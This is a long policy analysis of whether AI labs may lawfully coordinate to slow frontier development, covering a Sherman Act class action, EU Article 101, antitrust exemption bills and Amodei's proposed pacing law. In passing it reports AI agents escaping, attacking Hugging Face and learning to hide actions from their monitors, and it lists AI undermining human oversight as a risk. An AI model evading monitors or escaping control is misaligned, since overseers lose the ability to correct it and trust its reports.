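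The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't claim that the labs' fears are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Their argument is close to the holding of *Professional Engineers*, so they can win without disproving any of Amodei's warnings.

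The plaintiffs in this complaint say that the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They rely on executives' statements and press reports, and the complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Most price-fixing cases, by contrast, depend on secret meetings. The table lists the plaintiffs' main evidence beside a more innocent reading of each item.

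| Evidence | What the plaintiffs say it proves | A more innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay of 12 September calls for "industry-wide coordination" and limits on progress | An offer to competitors | A policy proposal that asks for government help |
| Musk posts "Dario is right" within about an hour | Acceptance | An opinion that commits SpaceXAI to nothing |
| Altman agrees on the need "to pace the frontier" and commits OpenAI to the essay's first step | Acceptance | A commitment to outside evaluators, which doesn't limit progress |
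| Hassabis calls the essay the right path forward | Acceptance | Support for the standards body that he had proposed two months earlier |
| OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says on 15 September that it has worked with Anthropic and Google for weeks | Confirmation that the labs were already coordinating | Talks about safety methods, which needn't involve pace |

The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. This allegation and Lehane's remark are their most useful evidence, because they suggest contact between the labs and not just similar opinions. The phone customers in *Twombly* had nothing as direct. But a court would still want to know what the labs discussed. If the group compared ways of building sandboxes, its meetings support the labs' account.

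The complaint also uses the labs' caution about antitrust law as evidence against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption before starting work. The government did not issue a waiver. Stan reports that the plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The inference is weak for Altman, because the work he meant needs no agreement on pace. It would also be odd to treat asking whether something is legal as evidence of guilt. Still, asking for a waiver makes it harder for a company to claim later that it never thought it needed one.

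Proving an injury is the plaintiffs' biggest difficulty. The government could challenge an illegal agreement before it had any effect, but private plaintiffs must show that it hurt them or threatens to. Subscription prices did not go up, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same monthly fee for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. A court could in principle calculate this loss. If 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a year of slower progress makes the service worth 5% less than it should have been, each subscriber has lost $240 × 0.05 = $12. The total is $600 million, or $1.8 billion after tripling. The 5% is invented, and the plaintiffs would have to prove the real figure by showing how good today's models would have been without the alleged agreement.

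Levine reports that the plaintiffs concede it is too early to see any effect, because the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop. Events since then haven't helped their case. Google released four frontier models in the autumn. OpenAI attributed its September pause to an escape, and Anthropic said it was delaying its next flagship to work on security and alignment. Slower progress for these reasons does not count as an injury under section 1 if each company decided alone. The plaintiffs' request for a court order is stronger than their request for damages, because it requires only a threat of future loss. They argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and release.

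SpaceXAI has asked to be separated from the joint case and has tried to invoke arbitration, a private procedure that usually replaces a public trial. It was not among the three companies that Lehane mentioned, and the best-known evidence against it is Musk's three-word post. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs were opposing both moves. By 16 November a federal judge had denied the request to separate, as *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported. That ruling was procedural and does little to show whether the labs made an illegal agreement.

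As of early December, there was no known ruling on whether the complaint passes the *Twombly* test, and no court had found any of the companies liable. In October, Levine scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. The complaint has a reasonable chance of surviving if the judge believes that the July meetings were about pace. If they weren't, it rests on executives' public agreement that AI is moving too fast, and they are entitled to share that opinion.

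In November four nonprofit groups made the opposite demand, asking a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. They rely on California's unfair competition law and say the companies are endangering the public. The two lawsuits are legally compatible, because a lab could be allowed or even required to stop on its own and still be barred from agreeing with its rivals to stop.

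### Europe's separate rule

Every large American lab sells in Europe, so an agreement between them would also have to satisfy Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements between companies that restrict competition in the EU, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A cap on the pace of training fits those words closely. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent, whose revenue exceeds $400 billion a year, the maximum would be more than $40 billion.

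Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. Exchanging sensitive plans at a single meeting can be enough. Public statements can also draw the Commission's attention. In 2016, 14 container shipping lines promised to change how they announced price increases after the Commission worried that they were using the announcements to signal to one another.

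European law gives companies a more explicit way to defend a restriction. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions, which the companies must prove. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must be indispensable to that benefit, and competition must remain in a substantial part of the market.

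A Dutch case shows how hard this is for an agreement to produce less. In 2013, electricity companies planned to close five old coal plants together as part of a national energy accord. The Dutch competition authority concluded that consumers would lose more from higher electricity prices than they would gain from cleaner air. It gave no credit for lower carbon emissions, because under the EU's emissions trading system other companies could use the permits the closed plants no longer needed. Labs that slowed down together would face a similar question if developers outside the agreement could carry on.

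The labs would have one advantage over the power companies, because a slowdown that prevented a disaster would protect people who pay for AI subscriptions, among others, and so give consumers a share of the benefit. The labs would find it harder to show that the restriction was indispensable, since they would have to explain why better sandboxes, outside evaluators or each lab deciding on its own to wait were not enough. A shared condition for release has a better chance than a cap on training, because the labs can tie the condition to a particular danger and lift it once that danger has passed.

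A US antitrust waiver would not settle whether an agreement between AI labs was legal under EU competition law. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), American exporters pointed out that a US statute exempted their export association from US antitrust law. The European Court of Justice replied that the statute allowed them to form a cartel but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both legal systems by competing. A waiver for AI labs would have the same weakness. A US law that itself limited training would put the labs in a much better position, because each could comply without making an agreement with its rivals.

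## Ways to slow down together without an exemption

Labs can cooperate on safety without waiting for Congress to change competition law. Miller, a lawyer at the firm Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing routes allow more cooperation than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is right about shared tests and incident reports. A common limit on speed is much harder to arrange through any of these routes, and the safest way to get one may be a law that imposes it on each lab separately.

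### Asking the Justice Department first

A company unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as the department's *What Is A Business Review?* explains. The labs would describe their plan in writing to the head of the Antitrust Division before carrying it out. The department would generally give one of three answers: it does not intend to sue, it declines to say, or it will sue if they go ahead.

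A favourable letter states only what the department intends on the day it signs, and the department can change its mind. But according to a department text reproduced by Patently-O (2013), it has never later brought a criminal case against a company that disclosed everything when requesting the letter. That record would matter a lot to labs planning a cap on training, because a court might treat such a cap as automatically illegal.

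The letter does not bind state attorneys general or customers. The subscribers in *Buist* could have sued even if the labs had received such a letter, though a judge might have found the department's reasoning persuasive.

The department restarted the programme on 8 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, said on 17 September that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting and that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Amodei had called for a waiver five days earlier. A lab might hesitate to ask because a refusal would make any later slowdown look worse in court.

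The answer need not take long. In spring 2020 the department and the FTC promised to reply within seven days to requests about joint projects against the coronavirus. One antitrust expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted AI labs to get "prompt (!)" replies too, either from the department or through the FTC's similar advisory opinions.

The labs can ask the agencies about a cap on pace. But another of the Chamber's experts doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against lost competition at all, because *Professional Engineers* arguably rules it out and the agencies lack the expertise. A shared test or a reporting scheme is much more likely to get a favourable letter.

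### Sharing warnings

The labs may not need to ask for antitrust clearance to share technical warnings. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by exchanging signs of a cyberattack, signatures that identify malicious code, or defensive measures, as long as they left out prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. In 2000 the department had cleared an exchange of this kind for the electric power industry's research institute.

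A lab that found a security hole like the one in Brotli could rely on this statement to warn its rivals. It is less clear that the statement covers a warning that models have learned to hide actions from their monitors, since that danger comes from the lab's own product rather than a hacker. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering an update to address threats from AI.

An update to the 2014 statement could settle that question and still not cover the pace of development. A legal analysis on Mondaq treats incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques as close to what the statement already covers, and release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier subjects because they involve output and strategy. The statement describes only how the two agencies use their discretion, so it can't block a private lawsuit.

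In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said the division monitors information-sharing in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He had been asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

### Joint research and testing

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives firmer protection because it binds courts as well as the agencies. Congress passed it for joint research in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule of reason standard*, a joint venture covered by the Act "shall not be deemed illegal per se", so a court has to examine its actual effects. A venture that wins a lawsuit may recover its legal fees if the suit was frivolous or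 brought in bad faith.

These two protections apply automatically. To also limit damages, the members must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement and disclose their names and the project's nature and objectives. A successful plaintiff then recovers its actual loss plus interest and costs, instead of three times the loss. If subscribers had lost $600 million, as in the invented example for *Buist*, the labs would owe about $600 million before interest and costs, instead of $1.8 billion. The limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notification.

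Suppose four labs set up a centre that tries to break out of each lab's sandboxes and publishes its methods. The Act fits this kind of joint research well. But its definition of a joint venture leaves out agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. It also leaves out most restrictions on how members sell products they developed separately. A cap on training restricts other research, and a shared condition for release restricts sales of each lab's own models. The labs could still defend such a restriction as ancillary to the centre, but only under ordinary antitrust law, where they would risk triple damages. Holland & Knight therefore calls the Act's protection partial.

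### Setting a standard

The labs could instead write a safety standard through an independent body. The Act protects a standards organisation in much the same way as a joint venture, if the organisation follows open and balanced procedures, decides by consensus and allows appeals. A private group of the four largest labs would not qualify.

The Act's protection for a qualifying standards body does not cover the companies that take part in it. When Congress added standards bodies to the Act, it did not change how the law treats those companies. A lab that used the body to keep out a smaller rival would still face ordinary antitrust law. The risk of such exclusion is real because, as aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass it.

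A standard can slow the labs down indirectly. If it required three months of testing and customers or insurers insisted on compliance, each lab would have its own reason to take the three months. The labs would again face legal danger if they promised one another to obey the standard, if they treated it as a maximum, or if it only limited how fast they could move, with no test of quality to justify it. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards body might be effective within current law. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

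### Guidelines that nobody has replaced

Lawyers used to start with the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. Under the guidelines' "safety zones", the agencies would ordinarily leave a collaboration alone if its members together held no more than 20% of the market, or if it was joint research and at least three other independent efforts could do comparable work. The leading labs would exceed the 20% limit, but two of them working together on safety research might have qualified for the research safety zone.

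The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said the document no longer reflected modern business, methods of analysis or case law, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). They did not replace it, and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions.

On 23 February 2026 the agencies, now under the Trump administration, opened an inquiry into new guidance. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* listed algorithmic pricing, information sharing and joint licensing among its subjects, but did not single out AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested a safety zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of the market. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, and no replacement was known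 by early December. They also had not published an AI version of the 2014 statement.

New guidelines would make joint testing easier to plan. They probably wouldn't help with a cap on training, because even the old safety zones did not apply to agreements that courts condemn automatically.

### Asking the government together

Joint lobbying is the only existing route that can lead to a cap on pace. Under *Noerr*, rivals may together ask for a law that would slow all of them down, without first filing anything with the antitrust agencies. The employees' letter of July 2026 is an example, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

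The protection does not cover lobbying of private bodies. The steel conduit makers in *Allied Tube* argued that packing the standards meeting was a form of lobbying, since many governments copied the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed because the body that voted was private. Labs that jointly lobbied a private standards organisation for a slowdown could therefore face the same antitrust claims as the conduit makers.

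The table compares the routes.

| Route | What the labs do | What they gain | Does it reach a cap on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Describe the plan in writing before starting | The Justice Department's current intentions | They can ask, but approval is unlikely and customers could still sue |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Share technical warnings only | Reassurance from both agencies | No, it covers only information |
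| Joint research venture | Sign an agreement and notify both agencies | Rule of reason and single damages | No, limits on members' other research fall outside the Act |
| Standards body | Work through open and balanced procedures | Protection for the body, not its members | Only indirectly, through a test that takes time to pass |
| Joint petition | Ask the government to act | Protection for the request | Yes, if the government then imposes the cap |

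### A law that orders each lab to slow down

If a law required every frontier lab to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, the labs wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Each lab would know that its rivals faced the same wait, and the law would penalize cheating, which the labs can't lawfully do by contract.

The law or a public agency has to set the limit. If the law told the labs to negotiate a limit among themselves, their agreement would still need an exemption. A state AI board run by the leading labs could also be subject to antitrust law if the state did not actively supervise it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state dental board was subject to antitrust law because practising dentists controlled it and the state had not actively supervised it. The board had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses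 out of the market.

Demis Hassabis has proposed something between self-regulation and direct regulation, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American stockbrokers' own regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, and that a government agency supervises it and approves its work. An AI version without those laws and that agency would be much closer to an ordinary trade association and would have the same antitrust problems.

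### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls and better data on AI's effects on jobs were "not enough". His essay of 30 November outlines a much stronger law. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe its five principles:

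1. Companies assess the risks of models that they train or use internally, as well as those they sell, and disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government bodies or licensed independent organisations test models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control, and the government can block a model it judges unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
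4. A lab waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to make future models more capable. Narrow exceptions allow safety and alignment work.
5. Authorities can stop the training or use of extremely capable models that don't meet safety standards.

Amodei would let states go further in most areas. Compliance would not protect a company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness.

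The wait is the most unusual of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away, and would let regulators extend it, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). An invented example shows how it would work. Suppose a lab takes 180 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Five generations then take

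180 + 90 + 45 + 22.5 + 11.25 ≈ 349 days

and every later generation put together would take less than 12 days more. Now add a 60-day wait after each model, and assume that the lab makes no progress on the next one during the wait. The five generations take 349 + 4 × 60 = 589 days, or 709 days with a 90-day wait. More importantly, each later generation still takes at least 60 days, so people have some time to study every model before it helps to build its successor. Anthropic's 14-day trial would stretch the five generations only to about 405 days.

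Labs would keep working with their older models during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter than the wait itself. Someone must also decide which models count as new. A lab might avoid the wait by training one model continuously and calling each version an update. The wait also limits how often a lab can move to a new model, but not how large an advance each new model can be.

Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The example supports his point about the waits, since five generations still arrive within two years. But his claim about the whole plan is too strong, because a regulator could use the fifth principle to stop a dangerous model for much longer.

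How useful that power is depends on whether the regulator can recognise a dangerous model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think neither scientists nor regulators can do so reliably. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. On the first two principles, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he likes audited risk reports but can't see how to write a requirement that an unwilling lab couldn't game. These objections are strong against relying on tests but weaker against the wait, which would apply to every new frontier model whether or not anyone had found something wrong with it.

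Another design would leave labs alone until there was clearer evidence of danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose defining thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a lab passed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research towards safety work or wider use of existing AI. This would hold labs back less if the danger never appeared. But it depends on someone measuring the automation of research accurately and early enough, and Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

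### Bills in Congress

No bill yet contains all of Amodei's principles. The closest one with known details is the FRONTIER Act, written by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would override only less strict state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The reported changes would show the government how fast the labs are automating research, but would not make the labs slow down.

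Anthropic has also circulated a draft. The leaked version would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics thought it set the bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that the government would never do it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. The leaked version differs enough from the November principles that it makes sense to wait for legislative text before giving the company credit for those principles.

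Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff and argued that merely slowing down is not enough.

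The temporary pause has one practical advantage over Amodei's plan. Inspectors would only have to establish whether a lab was doing advanced development, not whether its safeguards were good enough. The permanent ban is harder to apply. AI systems already outperform people at some intellectual tasks but not others, so the law would need a test for when a system had surpassed people overall. A lab would also have to predict the test's result before training a model, because once it had trained one that surpassed people, it would already have broken the law.

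Amodei rejects a halt for three reasons: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes labs can build it safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. The question is useful because such a pause would remove the first reason, so Amodei would have to defend his position with only the other two.

Congress could also weaken that first reason by slowing China down. Amodei backs three bills on chip exports, and lawmakers are trying to attach versions of them to the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, one of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The House leaders of both parties have voiced support for adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

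### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead of a law. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord has had some effect. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said this met its commitments under the accord. Thezvi thinks that may be true, but says the access falls short of what Altman promised on 12 September. For instance, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Anthropic, six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October,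 according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

These measures need no antitrust exemption, because each company can hire an auditor without limiting what it sells or trains. But the president's signature would not protect the six companies if they also agreed on a slower pace. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* argued that federal officials had known about their buying programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court said that officials' encouragement was no defence without the approval that Congress required.

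### Whether such rules protect the largest labs

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls Amodei's plan a very dangerous idea. He argues, according to Freedom Bunker, that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut out newcomers, and that nobody has explained how to keep the regulators themselves in check.

Compliance costs can have the effect he fears. Suppose that testing, audits and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year. A lab with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Congress could exempt smaller developers, as California did when it applied the strictest parts of SB 53 only to the largest. But a growing company would then face a large new expense just as it became a serious competitor. Publicly funded testing would reduce that expense, and evaluators would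 not depend on the labs for income.

The wait itself would probably put the leading labs at a disadvantage, because a startup that isn't training frontier models wouldn't have to wait and could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. Smaller companies have more reason to worry about the power to block models, because a regulator that relied on the big labs for expertise might come to see their methods as the only safe ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would encourage competition as well as require safety testing. Having both jobs would oblige the agency to notice when a safety rule was shutting companies out, though it would still have to recruit many of its experts from the industry it regulated.

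### Whether Congress can act in time

Amodei warned in September that a far more dangerous swarm of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months. Congress rarely passes a major law that quickly. In November, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but they do not take control until January. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' powers.

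Trump has rejected a slowdown, and he can also veto a bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. On those figures, Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even before a veto, most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans.

A bipartisan bill is therefore the realistic hope, and there are some signs of one. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched in November with more than two dozen House members from both parties. In an NBC exit poll, over half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Another large incident could change votes quickly, though a law passed in a panic might be a bad one.

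Congress could deal with part of the problem by setting the basic duties and letting an agency adjust the thresholds and the length of the wait as models improve. The agency could then respond to a new model without new legislation, but it could not act until Congress passed the first law.

The executive branch can act faster than Congress. The Commerce Department needed no vote in Congress to impose the export controls that interrupted Anthropic's models in June, and it lifted them within weeks after informal negotiations. Such orders need no agreement between labs, but a president can drop them as easily as impose them. Ramzanali and Lenhart also note that they are less open and less stable than legislation.

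States can also act without waiting for the federal government. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent audits. None of these laws limits how fast labs can develop AI. A state could try to add such a limit, but the labs would probably challenge it in court, and a federal law that overrode state rules could remove it.

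## The case for and against antitrust relief

Amodei's "waiver" could mean permission to discuss a slowdown or to carry one out. In September he asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Holland & Knight quotes another passage from the same essay, which says some coordination useful for pacing will need government support, and a footnote adds "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". A waiver for conversations would let labs compare ideas for a slowdown but would not necessarily protect them once they agreed on one, so it probably wouldn't permit a cap on the pace of training.

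Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Either the companies asked for more in private than Amodei did in public, or people disagree about what counts as narrow.

Regulators could not grant the labs an antitrust exemption by themselves because, as Mondaq notes, an agency's interpretation of the law can't create one. The labs would need a new law, or an existing one that lets the government approve their agreement.

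### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

The most detailed proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Representative Bob Latta had already offered a similar text in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House defence bill.

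The sponsors talked mostly about China. Their main worry was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's and so copies many of its abilities cheaply. But the bill covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, copying or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI giving substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
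- AI seriously disrupting critical infrastructure
- AI substantially reducing people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down
- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- Weak security that creates such a risk or lets one of the four countries get in

Under the bill, companies could share information and assistance about these risks and make agreements "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training" of AI. The bill would therefore permit a cap on pace if its purpose was to reduce one of the six risks. Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), describes this part as covering the deployment of "high-risk AI models". The bill's text is much broader, since it includes training and applies to AI of any kind.

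Suppose four labs agree not to start any training run above a certain size until they can detect agents that hide from their monitors. Under the bill, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that names the danger and describes the limit before it takes effect. They don't need a reply. If a customer sues, the labs must prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the danger. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose.

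The last condition, that safety be the exclusive purpose, could expose labs to lawsuits. A lab that joins the cap also saves money on computing and worries less about losing customers. If its executives dwell on those advantages in emails, a plaintiff will argue that the lab had other motives. The labs might win, but only after the kind of expensive lawsuit they wanted the exemption to prevent.

The bill of 23 July goes further than its earlier versions because it expressly covers the agreement to delay. Latta's amendment, and one that Schiff and Banks submitted on 13 July, protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. That wording might have protected labs while they discussed a slowdown but not once they carried it out.

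The July bill also drops a safeguard. Latta's version would have required labs to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have removed their protection by finding that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, the government can stop a sincere safety agreement only by showing that the agreement would probably increase the overall risk from AI, even if it would greatly harm customers.

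### Where the bill stands

No exemption was known to have become law by early December. The bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Its sponsors had also tried to pass it faster as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate ordered their amendment of 13 July "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote but did not adopt it.

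Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The words "sought to add" in her headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, suggest that it did not survive later negotiations. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Negotiators still had to agree on a final text when Lau and colleagues surveyed the talks on 1 December. Their account of the additions lawmakers wanted covers chip exports but doesn't mention antitrust.

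Congress has little time left to pass the exemption. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the defence bill and defence spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, but the two parties disagree about spending. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the outlook for both uncertain. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. The sponsors could then reintroduce the exemption with useful allies, because George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, who both back it in the House, co-chair the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

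### Two earlier exemptions

Congress has let competitors cooperate on security before. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, allows companies to make "voluntary agreements" that help provide for national defence. Companies that meet its conditions have a defence to antitrust claims, including claims under similar state laws.

The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may directly threaten national defence or the country's preparations for it. A government official then chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, and the Justice Department and the FTC take part. The government announces these meetings in advance, normally lets interested outsiders attend, and keeps a full transcript. Finally, the attorney general must find that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved with an agreement less harmful to competition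 or without any agreement. The approval expires after five years unless the government renews it. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has no expiry date, so a president could try to use it for AI without a new law. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which might cover an agreement on reporting dangerous escapes. A cap on training would be harder to justify, because Congress designed the section largely to help industry produce more. Using the section also requires a president who wants the agreement, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

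The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA) lets companies exchange signs of a cyberattack and defensive measures, and help one another deal with a threat, without getting approval first. It doesn't let them fix prices, divide up customers, organise boycotts, or exchange customer lists or "future competitive planning", which would cover most discussions of when to train or release a model. Labs can therefore use CISA to warn each other about a security hole, but it doesn't protect an agreement to slow down together.

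CISA lapsed in the autumn of 2025 as a government shutdown began, and Congress then revived it through short extensions. The last known extension ran to 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether another followed, so the Act may no longer be in force.

The Banks–Schiff bill borrows its basic approach from CISA, which let companies tell each other about attacks on their products. The bill would go much further by also letting companies agree to delay releasing their products.

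### What uncertainty costs

The case for relief starts with legal uncertainty inside the labs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that researchers often spot a danger that affects other companies' models but can't just call their counterparts, because their own lawyers don't think the law is clear enough to approve the call. Startups, which have fewer lawyers, may not even ask. The authors are not neutral, since their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors, but they do have some outside evidence.

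Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information. He testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. They held back despite strong commercial reasons to cooperate. Meserole also said that distillation had helped to cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

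A small calculation shows why a lawyer might say no to a harmless exchange. Suppose that a lab has learned how its agents hide from a monitor. Warning its rivals would be worth $5 million to the lab, because they would return the favour, and $50 million to everyone else. The lab's lawyers see a 0.5% chance that the warning will help customers win a lawsuit over $600 million in losses. With triple damages, the expected legal cost is

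0.005 × 3 × $600 million = $9 million

and the lab keeps quiet. If the court could award only single damages, the expected cost would be $3 million and the lab would share the warning. All these figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to the least certain of them. If the lawyers put the chance at 0.2%, the cost with triple damages falls to $3.6 million, and the lab should share without any relief.

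Agency guidance would help less than this suggests, since it doesn't bind customers or states. Congress still thought it necessary to pass CISA 20 months after the agencies' cybersecurity statement of April 2014. Just Security concedes that CISA may not have changed much about what the law allowed. CISA's main effect was to make companies sure that what they were doing was legal.

The labs' other argument is that a slowdown needs mutual assurance. An exemption would let them put that assurance in a contract. Under the Banks–Schiff bill, four labs could agree in writing to a cap, with any lab that broke it paying the others $1 billion, and a court could probably enforce the agreement. Business review letters and joint research ventures offer the labs no comparable assurance.

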